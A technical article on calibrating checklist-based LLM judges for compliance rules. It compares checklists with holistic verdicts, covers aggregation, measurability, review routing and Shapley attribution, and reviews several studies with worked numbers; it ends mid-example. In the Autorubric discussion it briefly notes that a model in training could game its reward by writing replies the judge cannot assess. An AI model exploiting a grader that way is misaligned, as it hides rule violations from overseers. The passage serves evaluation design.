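The researchers tested the method on 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench and about 10,200 pairs with human preferences from a collection called PPE. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the judge chose the right response.

| Method | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B | PPE, GPT-4o |
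|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 55.6 | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| Questions written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 41.5 | 55.2 |
| Questions written after seeing responses | 66.8 | 56.0 | 64.7 |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 | 71.2 |
| Same method, weights from a language model | 72.4 | 63.5 | 72.6 |
| Same method, whitened weights | 73.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 |

Naive questions made the judge much worse than having no checklist. Most of the improvement came from better questions. With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, recursive decomposition with equal weights scored 27 points higher than the naive checklist. Whitening added 3.3 points, or about 12 of the 350 pairs, and beat the language model's weights by only about three pairs. The 2.5-point gain over equal weights on PPE is more convincing because that set is far larger.

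A language model can also compare the questions in pairs and pick the more important one in each. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), weights derived this way improved preference accuracy over equal weights by up to 5.79%. The paper warns that the model may lack the knowledge to do this in specialised fields such as healthcare. All these results are for preferences, not calibration, and none of these methods ensures that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of compliance.

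### Agreement is not correctness

Agreement between judges is another substitute for human labels. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use it to estimate whether a question is measurable, meaning that competent graders can answer it consistently. Several language models answer the question for a number of texts, and the estimate is

measurability = (1 + texts on which all judges agree) / (2 + texts judged)

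If three judges agree on a question for nine texts out of ten, the estimate is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.83. If they agree on eight, it is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.80, the system would keep the first question and drop the second, then settle the remaining disagreements by majority vote. Adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of texts keeps the estimate cautious when there are few texts, so a question with one text and one agreement gets only 0.67. The method needs at least three judges, because with two it can't distinguish a question's reliability from the agreement of one particular pair.

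On a set of legal tasks with human labels, dropping the less measurable questions raised agreement with people from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. This is evidence that the filter removes some bad questions. However, agreement was measured only on the questions that remained, so part of the gain may come from leaving out the hard ones. A compliance team can't drop a requirement just because judges disagree about it. If a rule forbids misleading claims, the checklist must include a question about them.

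The measurability estimate predicts how often the judges will agree. Despite the system's name, it is not a calibrated probability of a right answer, because the judges can agree on a mistake. If three judges all accept a sarcastic apology in each of ten refusals, the apology question gets a measurability of 11/12 = 0.92 even though every answer is wrong.

The results on the legal tasks suggest this is a real problem. Measurability correlated at only 0.127 with agreement with the human labels. On two sets of financial reports, the correlations were 0.589 and 0.558, but the reference labels there came from language models. The judges were also more lenient than people on the legal tasks, answering favourably 55.6 to 62.9% of the time compared with 47.1%, and judges that are lenient in the same way will often agree with each other.

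A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make. In Rao and Callison-Burch's sample of 84 confident errors by the decision model Jev, the median answer of three language models repeated the error 82 times and matched the human label once. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes dependence between judges to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. *AGORA* (2026) estimates how reliable each judge is, but it uses only the judges' outputs, and the paper acknowledges that the result inherits any bias they all share.

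Even a modest set of human labels makes better weighting possible. Chen and colleagues describe, but did not test, a version that uses each judge's sensitivity (how often it answers "yes" when that is correct) and specificity (how often it answers "no" when that is correct). For a lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, a "yes" multiplies the odds that the right answer is yes by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, while a "no" divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so its "no" counts for much more. Multiplying these factors across judges still assumes that their errors are independent.

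### Labels, held-out data and refitting

The number of labels needed depends on how many weights the model has and how rare violations are. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten examples of the rarer outcome for each weight, so a model with four weights would need 40 violations. Finding that many means labelling about 400 randomly chosen refusals if 10% break the rule, or about 2,000 if 2% do. The model with only the minimum and the product needs half as many. Each text needs only one label, a verdict on the whole rule, instead of one per question.

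Published results roughly agree with this. Hashemi and colleagues found that LLM-Rubric did reasonably well with 20% of its training data, about 150 questionnaires, and no longer improved noticeably at 80 to 100%. But each questionnaire had up to nine answers, which give more information than a single verdict. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) reports that tens of labelled examples were enough to improve a small model's yes/no classifications, but better classification does not guarantee calibrated probabilities.

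A team may add known violations to its sample to get enough of them. It must then correct the intercept by adding

ln(odds of compliance in practice / odds of compliance in the sample)

If half the sample complies but 95% of texts do in practice, the correction is ln(19) = 2.94, and a prediction of 0.50 becomes 0.95. Without the correction, the model would rank texts just as well but predict far too many violations.

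The labels also determine what the probability means. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) fits a model to the scores of several judges, but the "human" preferences it predicts come from language models playing different people. Training on such labels would give the probability that a language model would approve of a text. For compliance, the labels should come from the people whose decision counts, who should reach their verdicts without seeing the judge's answers.

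The team should set aside some labelled texts for testing before fitting anything. It can use cross-validation on the rest to choose between models and set the penalty on large weights. As with recalibration, it should hold back whole texts, and Hashemi and colleagues likewise split their data by conversation. If the team rewrites a question after seeing which texts the checklist got wrong, those texts can no longer serve as a fair test. The team should use the fitted model instead of the plain product or the minimum only if it has a lower log loss or Brier score than both on the held-out texts.

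The weights are specific to one set of questions and one judge. If a team rewords a question or replaces the judge, a probability of 0.9 may mean something different, even if the rule is the same. The old human verdicts are still valid, so the team can run the new questions or judge on the labelled texts and refit the weights without new labels. It should also label a new random sample occasionally, because a change in the texts can spoil the calibration even if the questions and judge stay the same.

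A change to the rule takes more work because it can make old verdicts wrong. If the refusal rule no longer requires an apology, a refusal that failed only for lack of one now complies, but the team can't identify those refusals from a bare "no". With labels for each question, the team can apply the new formula to get new verdicts. This is a good reason to have annotators record which requirement a text broke whenever they reject it.

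After adding a requirement, the team usually needs new labels, but only for texts that complied before, since the others still break the rule. Until those labels are ready, the team can multiply the old model's output by the probability that the new requirement holds. If the old model gives a refusal a 0.88 probability of complying with the old rule, and the new self-harm clause holds with probability 0.88, the provisional figure is 0.77. This again assumes independence, but only between the new clause and the old rule.

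## Testing the checklist against a holistic verdict

A fitted aggregator can beat the product and the minimum and still do no better than asking the judge once about the whole rule. To find out whether splitting the rule improves the estimated probability of compliance, a team has to run both methods on the same texts and compare each with people's verdicts.

### A fair comparison

The checklist and the holistic verdict should use the same judge with the same settings. People should label each text by whether it obeys the whole rule, without seeing the checklist or the judge's answers. If the labels came from people's answers to the checklist questions instead, a text that broke only a requirement the checklist misses would be labeled compliant.

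Labels from a language model have a similar weakness. To test a generated checklist, Asgari and colleagues had a model write security reports and label which ones should pass. In every round, the judge's verdicts matched these labels on at least 71 of the 72 test reports, yet the checklist passed only 5.6% of the reports known to be correct. The model had written its "correct" examples to its own standard and included advice that the task did not require.

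A checklist spells out what the rule requires and makes the judge answer each point separately. Testing four versions of the verdict shows which of these helps.

| Version | What the judge reads | How the verdict arises |
|---|---|---|
| Plain holistic | The rule | The judge gives one probability |
| Guided holistic | The rule and the checklist | The judge gives one probability |
| Checklist with a fixed formula | Each question | The rule's logic combines the question probabilities |
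| Checklist with a fitted model | Each question | A model fitted to labels combines them |

If the guided verdict beats the plain one, writing out the requirements helped. If the checklist with a fixed formula beats the guided verdict, the separate answers helped too.

A fair comparison fits every version to the same labels. If a team fits weights on 400 labelled texts and compares the result with a raw holistic probability, any gain may come from the labels rather than the questions. The team should therefore use the same 400 texts to Platt-scale both the holistic probability and the output of the fixed formula. Hashemi and colleagues met this condition in LLM-Rubric, where both methods used the same labels and the same kind of network.

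Computation matters as well, because ten separate calls give the judge more of it than one call does. To match this, a holistic judge could reason for longer or answer several times and average the results. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* instead kept the judge, the inputs and the level of detail in the instructions the same, and reported the number of tokens as an outcome. The test should also keep to one way of asking the checklist questions, either separately or all in one call, since Rao and Callison-Burch found that the two gave results that differed in detail, although their main conclusions held for both.

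The team then calculates the ECE, Brier score and AUROC of the final verdict on texts it did not use for fitting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey that covers decision models, recommends splitting the Brier score to separate calibration from discrimination. If all the texts in a group have the same stated probability cₖ, and a share fₖ of them comply, then

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ / N)(fₖ − cₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ / N)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

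where f is the share of all texts that comply. Take a judge that gives 60 refusals a probability of 0.9, of which 45 comply, and 40 refusals a probability of 0.3, of which 8 comply. The three terms are 0.018, 0.073 and 0.249, so the Brier score is 0.018 − 0.073 + 0.249 = 0.194. Recalibration can remove the 0.018, which measures miscalibration. It cannot increase the 0.073, which measures how well the judge separates compliant texts from the rest. The 0.249 depends only on the texts, so it is the same for every method.

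Small test sets make ECE comparisons unreliable. By chance alone, even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.10 on 100 texts spread evenly over ten groups, and about 0.03 on 1,000 texts. The team can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the texts with replacement, recalculating both methods' scores each time, and checking how much the difference varies. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of automated marking, resamples by student to keep each student's answers together. A compliance team should likewise resample by conversation if several replies come from the same one.

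A low overall ECE can also hide errors among the texts that matter most. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) points out that the risk of a decision depends on calibration among the texts that a cut-off selects. Suppose a judge gives 100 of 1,000 refusals a 0.98 probability of complying, but only 90 of them do. If the other 900 probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is 0.008. A team that approves the 100 refusals without review would expect 2 breaches but get 10.

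The team should report separately how many compliant and non-compliant texts pass. At the same cut-off, a strict checklist will usually catch more violations than a lenient holistic verdict but also reject more compliant texts. To see which method better separates the two groups, the team can set each method's cut-off so that 95% of compliant texts pass, then compare the share of violations each catches. This requires probabilities, because with bare yes/no answers the team can adjust only the number of failures the checklist allows.

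### How a checklist can hide miscalibration

Suppose a checklist has nine easy questions and one difficult question about disallowed content. The judge always answers the easy questions correctly, with a probability of 1.00. It gives every refusal a 0.95 probability of passing the difficult question, but only 70% of refusals pass. Because every refusal passes the easy questions, the difficult one determines whether a refusal complies.

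| Measure | All answers pooled | Final verdict (product) |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Share that were favourable | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The pooled ECE is small because nine tenths of the answers have no calibration error, but the verdict has the full error of the tenth question. Adding 40 more easy questions would reduce the pooled ECE to 0.005 without changing the verdict. The pooled AUROC is high only because answers to the easy questions score higher than answers to the difficult one. Every refusal gets the same final probability, so the judge cannot distinguish compliant refusals from non-compliant ones. Recalibrating the difficult question to 0.70 would correct the ECE, but the verdict's AUROC would stay at 0.50.

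*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar problem with chains of questions, where a result is right only if every step is. In the one condition where errors at different steps tended to occur together, the product of the stated confidences was far above the actual success rate. Overconfidence in the individual steps raised the product by about 0.47, and dependence between the errors offset only about 0.05 of that. Checklists may behave differently, but they also multiply probabilities, so a team should check the individual probabilities before blaming the independence assumption.

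An average can also be accurate when the probabilities behind it are not. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) found that models that appeared well calibrated on whole responses were poorly calibrated on individual claims. If a judge's probability is 0.2 too high for one claim and 0.2 too low for another, the mean of the two is still correct.

Partial credit can give a high score to a refusal that breaks the rule, even when the judge answers every question correctly. Suppose 90 refusals pass all ten questions and 10 fail only the one about disallowed content. The scores average 0.99, although only 90% of the refusals comply. Recalibration could fix this by changing 0.9 to 0 if every refusal with that score breaks the rule. But if another 10 refusals comply and score 0.9 only because they lack an optional apology, recalibration can only give all 20 a probability of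 0.5, even though the answers to the individual questions distinguish the two groups.

No measurement on the questions can detect a missing requirement, which is why the comparison needs labels for the whole rule.

A judge may answer all ten questions from one overall impression, in which case its answers would contain little more information than a single verdict. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models often make the same decision under different criteria, even when the criteria call for different labels. The test set should therefore include texts that break exactly one requirement, to show whether only the relevant answer changes.

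Calibration can also depend on the form of the question. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested the decision model Jev on items with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. When each label was a separate question, Jev's probabilities averaged 0.38, so the three added up to an average of 1.14 instead of 1. When all three labels were options in a single question, its probabilities always added up to 1, which hid the excess. A calibration result for multiple-choice questions therefore may not hold for the yes/no questions on a checklist.

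### VERDI's sub-checks

Qi and colleagues compared holistic prompts with "sub-checks" for judging a recruitment company's AI-written text. With sub-checks, the judge lists the claims in the text, looks for evidence for each one, labels it as verified, fabricated or not found, and then gives a verdict, all in one call. For the rule that claims about a job seeker must be accurate, any fabricated claim means "no". Sub-checks split the text, whereas a checklist splits the rule, but both combine small judgments into a strict verdict.

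The paper's main comparison covers the first four rules below, and its text gives results for two more. All figures are accuracies for GPT-4.1-mini on about 476 labelled cases per rule.

| What the judge checks | Holistic prompt | Sub-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Text attributes claims to the job seeker | 96.2% | 98.7% |
| Attributed claims are accurate | 80.5% | 88.1% |
| Skills are relevant | 79.2% | 89.2% |
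| Text does not overpromise | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| Job details are accurate | 95.6% | 82.1% |
| Text is logically plausible | 100% | 91.4% |

Sub-checks improved accuracy most on the rules about accurate claims and relevant skills. Qi and colleagues attribute the two losses to sub-checks that were stricter than the original labels, and report that a review confirmed 67 outdated labels. Outdated labels may explain part of the losses, but the losses amount to about 105 additional disagreements with the labels. Rechecking labels mainly where one method disagrees with them also favours that method. A fair review would include a random sample of the cases where the method and the labels agreed.

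On the same two rules, the AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones rose by 0.07 and 0.16. AUROC measures discrimination, although Qi and colleagues describe these gains as better calibration. The second gain is hard to interpret. If the holistic prompt was right in every case, there were no wrong verdicts to separate, and its AUROC is undefined.

VERDI's main purpose is to estimate how likely each verdict is to be right. Since token probabilities were nearly all close to 1, VERDI instead takes three signals from the judge's written reasoning:

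- Step-verdict alignment is the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that agree with its final verdict.
- Claim-level margin is the share of claims on the majority side, whether supported or unsupported.
- The evidence grounding score is the share of quoted text that appears in the source, with longer quotations counting for more.

A logistic regression combines these with four counts: words, hedging words such as "partially", negations and quotations.

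The alignment and margin signals suit a majority decision better than a strict rule. In one of the paper's examples, a text describes a candidate with five years of Python experience, experience leading a team of 12, and a cloud-computing certificate. The résumé supports all but the second claim, so the judge answers "no". The margin is 2/3. The paper also gives the alignment as 2/3, but by its own definition it should be 1/3, because only one of the three conclusions supports "no". Both values reduce confidence in the verdict, even though one fabricated claim is enough to make "no" correct.

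The AUROCs below show how well each method separated GPT-4.1-mini's right verdicts from its wrong ones. SummEval tests whether summaries match news articles, FEVER tests claims against Wikipedia, and SciFact tests scientific claims against biomedical abstracts.

| Source of confidence | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Length of reasoning | 0.56 | 0.57 | – |
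| Agreement among five samples | 0.65 | 0.58 | – |
| VERDI | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The five-sample method ran on 500 cases per benchmark. On those cases, VERDI cost a fifth as much and led by 0.74 to 0.58 on FEVER, but by only 0.67 to 0.65 on SummEval. With GPT-5.4-mini as judge, VERDI's AUROCs on the three benchmarks were 0.76, 0.66 and 0.80.

VERDI also had an advantage because its regression learned from labelled cases, while the token probabilities were not fitted. For three open-weight Qwen models, the token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.33 to 0.49 because wrong verdicts tended to get higher values than right ones. A fitted model could reverse that order. For the largest Qwen model on SummEval, this would raise the AUROC from 0.325 to 0.675, above VERDI's 0.637. VERDI would still lead in the other five comparisons, but by less than the paper suggests.

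Much of VERDI's information may not come from the sub-checks. On the company's data with GPT-4.1-mini, the four counts alone had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the three reasoning signals and 0.83 for all of them together. On FEVER, the reasoning signals were slightly better than the counts, at 0.70 against 0.69. Consistent reasoning could also be wrong. In 59% of the errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the intermediate conclusions agreed with the verdict.

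Qi and colleagues report ECE after fitting for GPT-5.4-mini on six of the company's rules, including 0.046 for attributed claims, 0.063 for job details and 0.041 for relevant skills. The judge was right in 83 to 88% of these cases, which left enough errors to make the figures meaningful. But giving every verdict the same confidence, equal to the judge's average accuracy, would also produce an ECE near zero. The AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88 on these rules show that VERDI's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than a constant would.

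The worst ECE, 0.115, was on the rule with only two mistakes in 471 cases. Nearly all of that error must come from too little confidence in correct verdicts. Qi and colleagues call it overconfidence, but confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.004 of the error.

The paper reports no comparable ECE for holistic verdicts, but it applies VERDI to the reasoning from both kinds of prompt, on 500 cases from each of two benchmarks. AUROC was 0.71 with sub-checks and 0.75 with the holistic prompt on SummEval, and 0.72 and 0.66 respectively on FEVER. Both differences were within one standard deviation, so the confidence estimates worked about equally well with either prompt.

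### Ten requirements as a list or a paragraph

A higher pass rate can come from accepting more faithful responses, which is good, or from missing more unfaithful ones, which is bad. Asgari and colleagues' RAGTruth results show both. Their ten-question checklist passed 41.2% of the faithful responses, compared with 75.0% for the same requirements read as one paragraph and 80.6% for a plain holistic verdict. The checklist caught 95.0% of the unfaithful responses, while the holistic verdict caught 88.1%.

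The gap between list and paragraph may exist because the paragraph made the judge less strict. If the judge passes a response that draws an inference the requirements forbid, it has not applied the rule as written.

Alternatively, the judge may have weighed the requirements sensibly. In one example, a user asks why Oracle has two chief executives. The passages say that its founder stepped down and that two people replaced him. The response says that Oracle has two chief executives because the founder stepped down. Human annotators and the plain holistic judge considered this faithful, but the response failed two checklist questions, about unsupported inferences and unsupported answers. Read literally, the passages do not explain why the company chose two successors instead of one, but most readers would still consider the response a fair account of them.

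The right explanation depends on the purpose of the rule. The checklist was right to reject the response if the rule forbids every inference, but the response complies if the rule forbids only made-up information. RAGTruth's annotators looked for made-up information, so their labels support the second interpretation. A team could ask people to answer the ten questions. If they also found an unsupported inference, the paragraph had made the judge less strict; otherwise, the judge had read the question too literally.

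The pass rate for faithful responses alone does not show which format is better, and the paper's text does not report how many unfaithful responses the paragraph caught. If both kinds of error matter equally, the paragraph had to catch more than 61.2% of unfaithful responses to beat the checklist, and more than 93.7% to beat the plain holistic verdict, which used neither format.

The balance also depends on how common violations are. In 1,000 responses of which 50 are unfaithful, the checklist would catch about 3 more unfaithful responses than the plain holistic verdict, but wrongly reject about 374 more faithful ones. That would be worthwhile only if missing an unfaithful response were more than 100 times as harmful as rejecting a faithful one.

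The difference was smaller on SummEdits, a dataset of conversation summaries with human labels. The plain holistic verdict passed 91.1% of the consistent summaries and caught 76.0% of the inconsistent ones, while a checklist of ten questions passed 76.7% and caught 83.6%. The generic questions rarely required anything that a consistent summary lacked.

### When checklists improve agreement

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested whether a judge needs a checklist for every text. They used eight judges (GPT-4o and seven smaller models) and six ways of generating questions. The judges either chose the better response in each of 885 pairs or rated 250 single responses from 1 to 5. Each judge gave its verdict ten times.

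The researchers compared judging without a checklist, with one for every case, and with one only where the ten holistic verdicts differed enough. When using a checklist, the judge answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question and then reached its own final verdict, without a fixed formula for combining the answers.

When judges compared pairs of responses, selective use of the checklist significantly improved results in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and question-writing method. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B showed this improvement with all six methods, while four other judges showed it with none. Using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges. When judges rated single responses, selective use did not significantly improve results in any of the 48 combinations. The experts' own ratings of these responses correlated with each other at only 0.35 on the easier tasks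 and 0.52 on the harder ones, which limits how closely any judge could match them.

Furuhashi and colleagues also removed questions one at a time from checklists that had made their smallest judge less accurate. In about 40% of cases, removing a question brought the judge's ratings closer to people's, usually by a small amount. But the researchers read 204 of the questions that had reduced agreement most and considered 87% of them reasonable. A reasonable question can therefore reduce agreement, perhaps because the judge answers it badly or because the human raters did not apply it.

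These results concern accuracy and agreement with people, not calibration. Those from rating single responses are closer to a compliance test, because a compliance judge also sees only one response. The gains on pairs may not carry over, because choosing between two responses only requires ranking them correctly.

Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) found in *Prosa* that checklists can make judges agree more. Three judges scored the replies of 16 language models in 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, and the models were ranked by average score. In the holistic method, judges gave each reply a score from 1 to 10, using a checklist as guidance. In the checklist method, they answered each question separately, and the score was the share of "yes" answers. The two judges that differed most gave the same rank to 7 of the 16 models under the holistic method and 14 under the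 checklist method. Because the holistic judges also had a checklist, the gain probably came from answering the questions separately and not just from writing out the requirements.

After the team filtered the questions, all 16 ranks matched. This is weaker evidence, because the filter used the same judges' verdicts on the same models. For example, it removed questions that the two best models failed and the worst passed, which makes the remaining rankings more alike. Averaging also hides disagreement about individual answers, and a ranking can be stable even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. All three judges agreed in 83.8% of cases after filtering, down from 87.6% before.

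In *SCALES*, Nguyen and Ghose (2026) compared a single-prompt judge with a checklist on SummEval, using the average human rating of each summary as the correct score. On coherence, scoring by the share of "yes" answers was less accurate than the single prompt. A model fitted to the checklist answers was the most accurate method on all four qualities tested, and average agreement between four judges rose from 0.84 to 0.96.

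The comparison favors the checklist, because its model was fitted to human ratings of half the summaries while the single prompt was not recalibrated. Fitting alone can also increase agreement. If a model predicted the average rating for every summary, all the judges would agree perfectly, but their scores would not distinguish better summaries from worse ones. Nguyen and Ghose therefore recommend reading their agreement scores together with accuracy. The fair test would fit a model to the single-prompt scores using the same ratings.

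*DnA-Eval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that splitting an evaluation into parts and then combining them improved evaluation quality by up to 39.6%, depending on the judge and benchmark. That figure does not measure calibration.

### Calibration of both kinds of verdict

None of these comparisons reports ECE for both a checklist verdict and a holistic verdict from the same judge. Researchers have measured the calibration of holistic verdicts on their own. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), for example, calculated ECE, Brier scores and other measures for 14 models that chose the better of two responses.

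The closest design is that of *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), which compares direct and staged decisions on the same examples and measures calibration as well as accuracy. A model either chooses a narrow category directly or picks a broad category first and then a narrow one within it. The probability of a narrow category should be the same in both cases:

P(narrow) = P(broad) × P(narrow | broad)

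Deciding in stages resembles a checklist because it builds a probability from smaller judgments. But each narrow category has only one broad category above it, and the second probability is conditional on the first decision. A checklist usually asks about each requirement without assuming that the others hold. So even if staged decisions clearly improved calibration, that would not show that splitting a rule helps.

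*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests a different way of splitting a probability, based on whether an unknown fact is true. Suppose a judge gives a 0.3 probability that a user is referring to self-harm. It gives the reply a 0.5 probability of complying if the user is, and 0.8 if not. The combined probability should be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.71. If the judge gives 0.85 when asked directly how likely the reply is to comply, at least one of its answers must be wrong.

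For two frontier models, the direct and combined probabilities differed by only about 2 percentage points on average. Other models had larger differences that remained when the researchers reworded the questions. The differences varied from item to item, so a fixed correction could not remove them. Within every model, answers with large differences had two to five times the error of consistent ones, but which probability was more trustworthy depended on the model. A compliance team therefore cannot assume that a combined probability of 0.71 is better than a direct probability of 0.85 because it took more steps to calculate. The team needs labelled verdicts to find out which is more accurate for its own judge.

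## Handling doubtful cases and repairing the checklist

The judge won't be able to assess some texts. For example, a refusal might come with an attached file that the judge can't open. The judge can assess whether the reply declines clearly, apologises and avoids criticising the user, but it can't check the file for disallowed content. If it has to answer yes or no, it will guess, and readers won't be able to distinguish that guess from its other answers.

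### Questions the judge cannot answer

Autorubric, the framework by Rao and Callison-Burch, lets the judge return "cannot assess" and offers four ways to score it:

- Skip, the default, leaves the question out of the calculation.
- Zero counts the criterion as unmet.
- Partial gives it a set value, such as 0.5.
- Fail assumes the worst possible answer.

Zero and fail give different scores only for criteria with negative weights. If "contains disallowed content" has a weight of −1, "unmet" is the good answer, so fail applies the penalty and zero does not. The table shows the score for the refusal with the unreadable file when the other three questions each have a weight of 1.

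| Option | "Free of disallowed content", weight +1 | "Contains disallowed content", weight −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Zero | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Partial (0.5) | 3.5/4 = 0.88 | 2.5/3 = 0.83 |
| Fail | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

Skipping gives the refusal a perfect score even though nobody knows whether it meets the most important requirement. The score would still be 1.00 if the judge could assess only the apology. A harmless refusal that the judge can read in full gets 0.75 if all it lacks is the apology. In training, a model could therefore raise its reward by writing replies that the judge can't assess. Autorubric's prompt tells the judge to use "cannot assess" rarely, for problems such as missing attachments or garbled text. This makes skipping less common, but the resulting scores are just as misleading.

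Skipping is right when a question doesn't apply, such as whether a response acknowledges distress when the user has not mentioned self-harm. Autorubric's multiple-choice questions can include a "not applicable" option, but the framework scores it the same way as "cannot assess". If both are set to skip, an unreadable file loses no credit, and if both are set to fail, every refusal to a user who never mentioned self-harm loses credit. It is safer to put conditions in the formula and keep "cannot assess" for missing information.

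None of the four scores is a probability of compliance. Under a strict rule, the unread file matters only if the reply passes everything else, because a reply that insults the user breaks the rule whatever the file contains. If the reply passes everything else, the verdict is unknown until someone opens the file. A team that needs a probability can look at earlier refusals with unreadable files and use the share that turned out to be harmless. If that share is 60% and the other three probabilities are 0.97, 0.90 and 0.95, the product is 0.50, compared with 0.83 if the team skips the question.

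### When to send a case to a person

The obvious cases to review are those with a mid-range combined probability. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) describes a system in which small programs vote on which of two responses is better. If every program abstains or the combined probability is close to 0.5, the system sends the pair to a language model rather than a person.

A band around 0.5 makes sense only if both kinds of mistake cost the same. Let p be the probability of compliance, M the cost of missing a breach, R the cost of rejecting a compliant text and c the cost of a review. Passing the text costs (1 − p) × M on average, and rejecting it costs p × R. If reviewers are always right, a review is worthwhile when it is cheaper than both, which means

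c/R < p < 1 − c/M

If a review costs 1, a wrong rejection 5 and a missed breach 50, the team should review every text whose probability of compliance is between 0.20 and 0.98. These thresholds are right only if the probabilities are calibrated. If only 90% of the texts given 0.98 comply, passing one costs 5 on average, five times as much as reviewing it.

Wide bounds are another reason for review. For the refusal with question probabilities of 0.97, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, the Fréchet bounds are 0.80 and 0.90. If the team approves texts at 0.85 or above, it would reject this refusal using the product, 0.81, but approve it using the minimum, 0.90. The verdict depends on an untested assumption about how the requirements are related.

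A third reason is that one doubtful question may decide the verdict. This can happen when the combined probability is middling, but a middling probability is not the same as having one decisive question, as these ten-question checklists show.

| Question probabilities | Product | Product if a reviewer confirms the lowest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

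Both texts have a middling probability of compliance. In the first, the doubt is spread over ten questions, so a reviewer has to check the text against the whole rule. In the second, the reviewer can start with one question. A "yes" raises the probability to 0.91, and a "no" means the text breaks the rule.

A doubtful answer matters only if it could change the verdict. If the judge is 99% sure that a refusal contains disallowed content, there is little point in asking a person to settle a doubtful question about the apology. To check whether an answer matters, the team can set it to yes, then to no, and see whether the verdict changes.

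*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, combines several signals to decide which records need review. The judge assesses each record three times, and at least two valid votes must agree. The system flags a record if the verdict is uncertain, the votes are split, or the votes for the winning verdict have an average confidence below 0.8. It records a technical failure separately as a "judge error", so that nobody mistakes a failed request for real doubt. The paper uses confidence only to select cases, not as a calibrated probability. This is reasonable, since selection only requires doubtful verdicts to be wrong more often than others. But without calibration, we cannot infer from the 0.8 cut-off how many errors remain among the cases that nobody reviews.

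Qi and colleagues measured this for VERDI, which estimates confidence from the judge's written reasoning. They used the cut-off that maximises the share of errors flagged minus the share of right verdicts flagged. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the results on three of the recruitment company's rules were:

| What the judge checks | Flagged for review | Errors caught | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
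| Attributed claims are accurate | 17.6% | 71.1% | 95.3% |
| Job details are accurate | 22.9% | 87.7% | 97.1% |
| Skills are relevant | 22.2% | 79.3% | 96.8% |

Reviewing the same number of cases at random would catch 18 to 23% of the errors, so VERDI's selection was about four times as effective. The figures are approximate. On attributed claims, for example, the judge's overall accuracy of 83.0% implies that the unflagged verdicts were 94.0% accurate, not 95.3%. Choosing the cut-off also requires labels, and the chosen cut-off will usually do somewhat worse on new cases. The company's data are private, so other researchers can't check the results.

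VERDI still missed 12 to 29% of the errors on these rules, and it tends to miss cases where the judge's reasoning is consistent but wrong. A second judge may repeat such errors, as Rao and Callison-Burch found with Jev's confident mistakes, so people should also review a random sample of the unflagged verdicts.

### Finding the question that causes wrong verdicts

The labelled texts that reviews produce can show which questions need repair. Asgari and colleagues analyse them with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Just counting how often each question fails a text is misleading, because several questions may fail the same text. The Shapley value has a simple exact formula when a text must pass every question on the checklist.

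Take one text that fails, and let U be the set of questions with unfavourable answers. Start with an empty checklist, which passes everything, and add the questions in random order. The verdict changes to "fail" when the first question in U arrives, and nothing added later changes it back. Each question in U is equally likely to arrive first, so it causes the change in 1/|U| of the possible orders, where |U| is the number of questions in U. A question outside U never causes it. The Shapley value is the share of orders in which a question causes the change:

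value of question j = 1/|U| if j is in U, and 0 otherwise

The questions that fail a text share responsibility for the failure equally. Each share counts as catch credit if the text really breaks the rule, and as false-fail blame if it complies. A question has a unique catch when it is the only one to fail a non-compliant text.

Suppose the refusal checklist has the usual questions D (declines clearly), A (apologises), N (avoids criticism) and F (free of disallowed content). The writer has also invented a requirement, R: "Does the reply suggest somewhere else to get help?" The judge answers all five questions correctly for four refusals.

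| Refusal | Obeys the rule | Unfavourable answers | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contains disallowed content | No | F | 1 |
| 2. Lacks an apology and other sources of help | No | A, R | ½ |
| 3. Same as 2, and insults the user | No | A, N, R | ⅓ |
| 4. Complies, but suggests no other help | Yes | R | 1 |

Adding up the shares gives these totals:

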